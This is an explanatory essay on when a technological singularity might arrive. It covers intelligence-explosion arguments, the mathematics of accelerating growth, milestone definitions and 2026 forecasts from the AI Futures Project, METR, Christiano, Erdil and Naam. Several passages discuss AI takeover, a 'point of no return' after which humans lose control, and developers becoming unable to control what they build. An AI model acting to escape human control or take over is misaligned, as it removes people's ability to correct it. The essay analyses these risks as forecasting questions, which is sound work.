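# When a Technological Singularity Might Come, and Whether Its Course Will Be Settled Before 2030

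## What a singularity is, and the different dates people forecast

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that earlier trends no longer predict what comes next. Most people who expect one think that artificial intelligence (AI) will bring it about by doing the research that improves AI. Forecasts of the date vary widely. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was already in the singularity. Others expect it in the 2030s or much later, and some think it will never happen. A separate question is when it will become too late for people to change how the singularity turns out. Forecasters often give one date as if it answered both questions, and often do not say which event they mean.

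### Where the idea comes from

The basic argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

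Good's argument proves less than he thought. It shows that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better, how long the work would take, or whether the next step would be harder. If each improvement were smaller or slower than the last, the process could stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied the missing condition by comparing the process to a nuclear chain reaction. To keep it going, each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

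Good also assumed more than his argument needs. A machine that beat people only at designing machines would start the same loop. This is why today's forecasters pay more attention to whether AI can do AI research than to whether it can do everything.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" for the arrival of minds greater than human ones, whether through AI, computer networks, links between brains and computers, or biology. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He noted that John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, though von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress.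 Vinge's main analogy was with evolution. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this much faster still would leave people roughly as far behind as people left the animals. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded". Science-fiction writers had already found that they could no longer write plausibly about a future with characters cleverer than themselves.

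### Three meanings of one word

"Singularity" now has at least three meanings. One is Good's intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides it further by what AI would have to improve. Better software might be enough, or AI might also have to improve chip technology, or both chip technology and chip production. The difference matters for dates because training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory.

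Another is an economic singularity, in which growth keeps accelerating to many times any rate seen before. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, described it as a boundary that computing and AI might cross, after which improvements cascade through the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish two versions, one in which the growth rate rises without limit over time and one in which it rises so quickly that output becomes infinite by a particular date.

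The remaining meaning, Vinge's, is a horizon past which prediction fails. The strong form of this claim is that nobody can predict a mind cleverer than their own. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did. But a weak player who couldn't predict its moves could still have predicted that it would beat them, so a good deal may remain predictable even when the details are not.

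These things need not happen together. An intelligence explosion could run for some time inside a few data centres while the economy grew at its usual rate because, as Nordhaus points out, production also needs labour, energy and natural resources, and consumers also need physical goods such as food. Growth could also accelerate under AI systems that people understood fairly well. In their strong forms, the ideas conflict. Yudkowsky noted that extending today's smooth curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the claim that the future is unpredictable and the claim that progress will suddenly speed up.

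### Steady growth and runaway growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite after a finite time. A simple example with doublings produces one.

Suppose that AI capability, on some scale, doubles every 12 months. This is exponential growth. After ten years capability is 1,024 times its starting level, and after twenty years about a million times. It keeps growing forever but is finite at every date. The price of computing has fallen roughly exponentially. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012.

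Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5. The total time is

12 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 24 months.

If the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, two doublings are complete after 18 months, three after 21 and four after 22.5. Infinitely many fit into the first 24 months, so in theory capability becomes infinite two years after the start. More generally, if each doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before, the total is 12/(1 − *b*) months, which is 24 months when *b* is 0.5 and 40 months when it is 0.7. If *b* is 1 or more, capability never becomes infinite.

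The model must stop being accurate sometime before month 24, because the doublings become impossibly short. The twentieth would take about one minute, and in that minute people or AI systems would have to think of an improvement, build it into a new AI system, and put that system to work on the next improvement. The thirtieth would take about a seventeenth of a second.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models believes growth would literally become infinite. The models can still be useful, just as an exponential curve describes a growing animal population until the animals become overcrowded. A model that fits only for a while may fit for long enough to matter. In the example, the first ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, finish about 17 hours before the 24 months end.

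Ord also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose the *n*th doubling takes 12/*n* months, so that successive doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on. Their total time has no limit. It passes 24 months at the fourth doubling and keeps growing. More than 12,000 doublings would fit into ten years, which is an absurdly large number but still finite. So evidence that AI progress is accelerating, even faster than exponentially, does not by itself show that the curve will reach infinity in a finite time.

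### What exactly is supposed to arrive

"The singularity" has no agreed starting point, so careful forecasters forecast dates for narrower milestones. The most detailed set comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The table combines definitions from *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

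| Milestone | What the AI can do | The test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | All of an AI company's coding | The company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of the company's AI research | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all intellectual tasks, at least as well as top human experts | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
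| Superintelligence | Virtually all intellectual tasks, much better than the best humans | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional |

The tests for the coder and the researcher compare AI without people to people without AI. A company's AI could pass either test while the company kept its entire staff, because people and AI together might still do better than AI alone. So a lack of layoffs would not show that the milestone was still ahead.

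The definitions also limit the resources a system can use. In the AI Futures Project's version, the automated coder has to do its work on 5% of the company's computing power, so a system that needed every chip the company owned would not count.

Comparing forecasts of different milestones doesn't show who is more optimistic. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the automated coder and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years, which leaves a 40% chance of a longer gap. Someone who forecasts an automated coder in 2028 and someone who forecasts superintelligence in 2032 may therefore agree about both dates. Forecasters can also agree about one milestone and disagree about another. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher likely to arrive during 2027, but their chances for top-expert-dominating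 AI before 2028 ran from 35% to 65%.

The wording of a question alone can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of every human occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend. It suggests that many respondents had not thought the question through.

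### Capability, the economy and the point of no return

Even a well-defined milestone marks only the date when a capability first exists, possibly inside one company and unknown to anyone else. The economy visibly changes at another date, and people lose the ability to alter the outcome at a third. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) lists six things people mean when they ask how much time is left. One is the point of no return, after which human decisions can't, in practice, change the outcome.

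Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, had argued that this is the date to plan around, because the chance to prevent a takeover may have passed years before an AI is openly in charge. He defines the date a little differently, as the day when people trying to reduce the risks from AI lose most of their ability to do so. This condition is weaker than Mowshowitz's and concerns a particular group. For example, a small research community could lose its influence while a large government still had a lot.

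The point of no return could come before the economy changes, because the two may depend on different capabilities and different delays. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run, which is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers but perhaps cheap for a political faction that wants a brilliant adviser. Speeding up the world economy also requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which may take longer than winning a political struggle. Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo concedes that the analogy is far from perfect. It shows that this order of events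 is possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely it is with AI.

The point of no return could come before the decisive AI exists, if companies and governments become so committed to building it that nobody can stop them. It could also come long after both the capability and the economic boom, because people might keep a very capable system under control, or governments might still be able to regulate the companies and restrict the chips while the economy accelerates. Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return may fall years after growth takes off.

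It may also have no exact date, because both Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz expect influence to be lost gradually. If they are right, any date depends on how much loss counts as too much.

### How to read a forecast

A forecast is best given as a spread of probabilities over many years, but people usually quote only one number from it, most often the median. This is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it can differ from the most likely year. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and 5% to each year from 2030 to 2040. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, and the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will not happen in 2027.

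Real forecasts are often more lopsided than that. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by the middle of 2027, a 50% chance by the middle of 2032, and a 90% chance only by 2085. According to the AI Futures Project, one reason for the long tail is that computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly in later years, so if the milestone is hard to reach, the remaining progress will take longer. Quoting only "2032" leaves out the real chance that the date is much earlier or much later. Forecasters who use the same model can also differ. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder at that time was late 2029.

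The same distinction explains a common complaint about *AI 2027*, a scenario that the group published in April 2025. *AI 2027* depicts an intelligence explosion in 2027. Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder, an earlier and more demanding version of the automated coder, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2030, but many readers took the title as the authors' median.

Many forecasts are also conditional. When Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, they were assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they called for a pause. These positions are consistent, because the forecast was about what would happen if nobody acted. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown big enough to rule it out. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%, so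 the milestone goes from likely to unlikely even though the person's view of the technology hasn't changed. Since such a forecast is conditional on there being no slowdown, it is not evidence about whether people could still bring one about.

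## The case that an intelligence explosion begins before 2030

People who expect an intelligence explosion before 2030 mostly argue that AI already does a large part of the work of AI research, that most of that work has results somebody can check, and that AI is improving fastest at checkable work. They conclude that AI will soon do nearly all of the research, and that years of progress will then take months. They think this could happen without a scientific breakthrough, as long as companies keep doing what they were already doing in 2026.

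There is plenty of evidence for the first step. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because Claude wrote it. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), cites Anthropic figures showing that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. According to OpenAI figures he also cites, the tenth of its researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 worth by the end of August.

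Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) provides evidence that AI is best at checkable work. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, the time horizon is about 20 times as long as on the test tasks used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The author had expected it to be about four times as long.

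According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. Once a company has an AI that can do this research, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. The copies can work day and night, and the improvements they find go into the next set of copies.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

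Early in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected it to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 plausible. He calls this second milestone superintelligence, though it is closer to what the AI Futures Project calls top-expert-dominating AI.

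Patel changed his mind partly because of evidence from inside Anthropic and OpenAI and partly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, as he tells it, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving open problems, though perhaps only ones that nobody had tried hard to solve. That autumn, OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.

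The obvious objection is that mathematics involves more than proof. Toby Ord has argued that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that the ability to ask such questions may matter less than people supposed, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without it.

Patel thinks it should matter even less in AI research, because mathematicians and AI companies have different goals. Mathematicians want to understand, and they care about many hard conjectures mainly because trying to settle them might produce a new theory. An AI company wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can use the change without knowing why it works. Testing thousands of possible changes would therefore be a very good way to improve a model, even though a similar approach would be a poor way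 to do mathematics.

Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen that attention, a way for a model to pick out the relevant parts of a long text, would help with parallel training and long sequences. If Douglas is right, the transformer came from combining existing ideas, which a tireless system that has read everything ought to do well. But one example chosen with hindsight is weak evidence, because it is easier to find a short route to an invention once you know what the invention is.

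### How a doubled pace becomes a 1.7-fold speed-up

The most influential piece of evidence for the early dates is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project concluded that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate.

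It might seem that the answer should be 1.8, since 80% of an extra 100% is 80%. But separate causes of a speed-up usually multiply. To split a doubling between causes that multiply, you split the exponent:

2 = 2^0.8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 1.74 × 1.15

AI then accounts for a factor of 1.74 and everything else for a factor of 1.15, which fits the published 1.7.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a factor of 1.7 would be substantial. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. She starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both the computing power used to train it and the quality of the methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If these matter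 equally, so that output is proportional to the square root of their product, then with the same computing power, doubling the output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

So the researchers must be doing four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, leaving harder ones. She compares this to every researcher getting ten working days for each day that passes. She stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, but in informal polls Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12. If better AI then speeds the researchers up further, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

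### The AI Futures Project's forecasts and methods

On November 10, five days after METR published, Lifland and colleagues forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 and top-expert-dominating AI would have a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. This was an abrupt change from August, when Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, even though he expected it sooner than his colleagues did.

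The group used several methods. All but the last are fairly simple extrapolations.

| Method | What it relies on | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research judgement | The recent rate of improvement at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
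| Uplift per capability point | How much more uplift each gain on a capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | A loop in which better software alone keeps speeding up research | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered full model | Only those runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Research judgement, which the group calls "research taste", is the skill of telling which experiments are worth running. The group extends the recent trend of improvement in a straight line until AI reaches the required level. This assumes that automation won't speed up progress further, so if the explosion has begun, the method gives too late a date. It gives July or September, depending on whether the forecaster allows for uncertainty about the model's settings.

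Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) introduced the labour uplift method in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, to forecast the automated coder. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. For example, an uplift of 3 has a remainder of 2, which doubles to 4 and then 8, giving uplifts of 5 and then 9. They continue until the uplift is large enough for the milestone. This method gives the latest of the six dates. The group says the date could be too late, because the method leaves out the effect of automation on the pace, or too early, because staff may be exaggerating how much AI helps them.

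They probably are. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report in May, thought that a staff survey gave little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli converts into an uplift of about 1.3. The full uplift must be larger, because the comparison is with an older model rather than with no AI, but 1.3 is far below 12.

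The method based on automation levels extends a graph Anthropic published, and it too ignores any further speed-up from automation. The next method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Lifland and colleagues infer that each additional point has recently increased uplift more than the point before it, and they extrapolate that trend. The resulting date is December 2027 if the staff's reports are accurate, or July if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier and the whole speed-up has happened since.

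Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has a simple model in which superintelligence arrives in around a year. The model assumes a "software-only singularity", in which research keeps speeding up without more or better chips, so someone who doubts that the speedup can sustain itself has no reason to accept the one-year estimate.

The filtered model is the most elaborate of the six. The AI Futures Project ran its full model with many different settings and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those runs is February 2027. This is earlier than the straight-line date, partly because AI's research judgement is already good in most of those runs (in the median run, it matched a median human researcher's by September 2026) and partly because the full model counts further automation. When the group also required a speed-up of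 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months is slower than the rise in most of the runs that passed the first filter.

I would also expect a statistician to object to the filter first, if only because so few futures pass through it. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had a chance of under 4%, even under Kokotajlo's settings. Filtering is the right fix if the model was sound and its settings were merely too cautious. But if the model leaves out something important, the remaining runs may match the November figure for the wrong reasons and become inaccurate after that. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the forecast missed and reached no strong conclusion.

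Most of the table's six methods depend on facts about one company, and several depend on the same METR estimate or the same staff reports, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence for 2027. Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move closer, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

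### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, and once led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year. By superintelligence he meant systems that are much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Patel describes them in his summary as powerful enough to overthrow the government.

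Christiano's one-in-three forecast for November 2027 assumes that development stays on its current path and nobody slows it. He thinks it pretty likely that people will need to slow it in some way, so this is not his overall forecast. He separately put the chance that AI takes over nearer to 10% than to 1% over the next year, and significantly above 10% if developers press ahead without precautions that slow them down.

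Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's main short-term worry, that AI development "is increasingly automated". In his scenario, automation inside the companies increases the amount and quality of AI research labour, better systems follow quickly, and at some point the developers can no longer control what they are making. Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre, without years of practice in the outside world, could still have abilities that people could not match.

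Christiano's forecast is about as aggressive as the AI Futures Project's. His probability looks lower than the project's for top-expert-dominating AI, but he set a higher standard and allowed slightly less time. He joined OpenAI's board shortly before the interview and said he was speaking as a private citizen. He advised companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen, which would do little to help OpenAI's sales.

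### What company leaders and staff expect

AI companies have been predicting early dates for some time. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board, within five years. Anthropic predicted what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says the prediction was imprecise and probably won't come true. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has put the chance of fully autonomous self-improvement before the end of 2028 at around 60%.

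In early November 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. Cotra explains that the threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

These people have a great deal of money at stake. A company that expects to build superintelligence in two years can ask investors for far more than one that expects to sell office software. But exaggeration to raise money doesn't explain everything. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used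 the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. And Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that company leaders have recently been only slightly too optimistic. Company leaders see the unreleased models, so their statements deserve some weight, but those statements can't serve as an independent check on evidence from the same companies.

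### Where the argument is weakest

The claim that AI research is checkable work is weaker than it first looks. Redwood Research also compared METR's test tasks with a random selection of the tasks people do inside AI companies, and found that AI's time horizon was two to three times shorter on the company tasks. Combined with the factor of 20 for easily checked software tasks, this makes AI's time horizon on ordinary company work 40 to 60 times shorter than on the work it does best. A lot of the work in an AI company therefore can't be much like proving theorems. Checking AI research also takes more resources than having a computer verify a formal proof. Testing a new training method takes chips and time, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

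Patel could answer that AI companies will rearrange their work to suit what AI can do, as factories did for electric motors. That is plausible for AI research, but less so for the other skills that top-expert-dominating AI has to master, such as running a business or negotiating, where results may take years to arrive and are hard to interpret. Tadepalli points out that METR measured only progress toward automating AI research. People who expect a long wait often accept that AI will soon automate that research but argue that it will then be short of data from other fields, so METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. The evidence for a superhuman AI researcher by 2028 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for superintelligence by then.

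Outsiders also can't see much of the evidence. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The dates are sensitive to the inputs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the AI-driven speed-up is 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3. If the pace did double but AI caused only half of the acceleration, the speed-up is about 1.4. *R&D compute explains much of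 Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's share is below half, because a company whose researchers get faster will also give them more chips for experiments. The February 2027 date came from keeping only the runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7, so someone who believes the figure is 1.3 has no obvious reason to accept that date.

Finally, the trends are very short. The doubled pace covers about a year, and METR thought that causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, so AI may have driven the faster pace for only some months. Over such a short period, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. By Anthropic's figures, Claude led about 1% of the research work in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% early in 2028. An S-shaped curve, which is how new technologies often spread, passes 99% around June 2027.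 Neither calculation allows for the possibility that the last few tasks are the hardest.

Both of those dates fall before 2030, so an error of this kind weakens the forecasts for 2027 more than it weakens the general case. The general case would suffer more if the recent acceleration turned out to be temporary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. That acceleration did not require AI to do the research. A new method can speed up progress for a year or two and then yield little more, and with so few months of data, its effect would look much like the start of an intelligence explosion.

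## The case that it comes later, or not at all

Most people who argue against an intelligence explosion before 2030 accept that AI is improving fast. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) splits the early view into three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, which will speed up progress dramatically; that this will quickly produce superintelligence; and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Each claim combines a direction with a speed, so someone can accept the direction of all three and still think the dates are wrong.

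Some doubters expect AI to take over human work, but probably not this decade. Others expect no intelligence explosion, either because they think AI self-improvement is too weak to sustain itself or because they think the world adopts new technology slowly. The two groups disagree about what the 2030s will look like, though people often treat them as one.

### Erdil's one chance in five

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is the best-known member of the first group. On 27 November 2026 he debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they mainly disagree about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil puts at around 20% and Kokotajlo at above 50%. In the debate, Erdil gave a range of 10% to 20% over the next three years.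 His median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil still sees some chance of an explosion before 2040. If an explosion would lead to full automation soon afterwards, his figures imply a chance of roughly 3% to 7% in each of the next three years, and roughly 3% to 4% in each year from then until 2040.

The two men differ most over the software-only singularity. As Erdil describes it, a company has a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from data that AI generates. Better AI uses that pool more efficiently to do AI research, which produces better AI. This becomes an explosion only if the gains continue through many factors of ten before they run out, giving perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks this could happen, but he doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it will. The debate appeared three weeks after METR's report on Anthropic,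 so he would have known about the report.

His older reasons for expecting a long wait concerned abilities that AI lacked. On an Epoch AI podcast in spring 2025, he said he expected it to take at least 30 years for US economic growth to pass 5% a year. He pointed to AI's slow progress at acting on its own over long periods, at common sense and at routine physical work, and to its failures on simple tasks that depended on context. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. A possible explanation is that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve sight and movement, while people have done formal mathematics for only a few thousand. Mathematics may therefore be a fairly simple skill that people are bad at. If so, the Navier–Stokes proof is weak evidence about when AI will be able to run a building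 site.

Mathematics should come early on this theory, but it came even earlier than Erdil expected. He said on the podcast that some of his predictions in a November 2023 exchange with Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra had been too conservative, and gave mathematics as an example.

Some of the missing abilities may also require experience that nobody has recorded. AI can practise proofs inside a data centre because a computer can check every one, but learning to run a hospital ward may take a lot of time on hospital wards, where the results of a decision can take months to appear. A company can't get that experience by using its chips more efficiently. Kokotajlo replies that needing so much data is itself a research problem. Once AI does all the research, he expects such limits to "melt away relatively quickly", leaving AI that learns fast from all sorts of experience. He is probably right that a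 solution exists, since people learn jobs from far less data than today's AI needs, but their example is little guide to how long the automated researchers would take to find it.

Erdil also expects the big changes to come from automation across the whole economy, not mainly from AI research. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines did multiply the power available, but other changes may have mattered as much. Erdil's dates are also later because he defined full automation of remote work as automating "literally everything" that people do remotely, and the last few tasks could take much longer than the rest.

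In that interview Patel asked Erdil why full automation of remote work would take another 30 years. Nineteen months later, Erdil's median for it was only about 14 years away. His forecast has moved a long way towards Kokotajlo's. This doesn't imply that he will keep moving in the same direction, because if he had good reason to expect that, he should move now.

### What Erdil and Kokotajlo agree on, and how to check them

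Patel had planned a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Both thought that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that society needs a sensible plan on either forecast. They also agreed that if a safe transition to superintelligence needs a global treaty, the US should stop antagonizing China. They disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people and how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. Erdil also thought it was too early to pause AI development.

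Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online shop for PC games, and control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. If AI falls well short of this, he was too optimistic about the kind of ability he used to say was missing, and the wait is probably longer than he thinks. If AI manages it, that would be evidence against a much longer wait than Erdil expects, but it would not favour him over Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027 unless companies slow down. The strongest evidence against Erdil would be a company making years of progress in a few months while its chips and real-world data hardly grew.

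Even waiting until 2029 won't settle the argument, because neither outcome would prove Kokotajlo or Erdil right. Suppose Kokotajlo's probability is exactly 50% and Erdil's is 20%. If the explosion happens, a previously neutral observer should think Kokotajlo's view 2.5 times as likely as Erdil's (50/20). If it doesn't, the observer should think Erdil's view 1.6 times as likely as Kokotajlo's (80/50).

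### Naam's argument that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam is a futurist and novelist who was early to predict the rise of cheap solar power and batteries. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, published on 27 September, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks and already helps to improve itself. He expects it to progress incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, "let alone run away".

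Naam argues in part that progress keeps getting harder. Researchers use up the easier ideas first, so holding the pace steady takes exponentially more resources. Suppose the next improvement needs twice as much research as the last one, and AI lets researchers do twice as much in the same time. The improvement will take as long as the last one did, and without AI it would have taken longer. Naam thinks better AI may be necessary just to maintain the present rate of progress.

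A simplified version of the loop shows how strong his claim is. Recall the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps going only if each improvement triggers, on average, at least one more of similar size. If the loop has to be five times stronger to reach that point, each improvement now triggers only 0.2 of another. The whole chain adds up to

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1.25.

Self-improvement therefore adds 25% to what people would have achieved without it, and then dies out. If the loop would have to be ten times stronger to sustain itself, self-improvement adds about 11%.

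Interconnects' essay *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI models become central to building new models, but that the more chips and agents a company applies to a problem, the more of their work gets lost or repeated. The essay draws on the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

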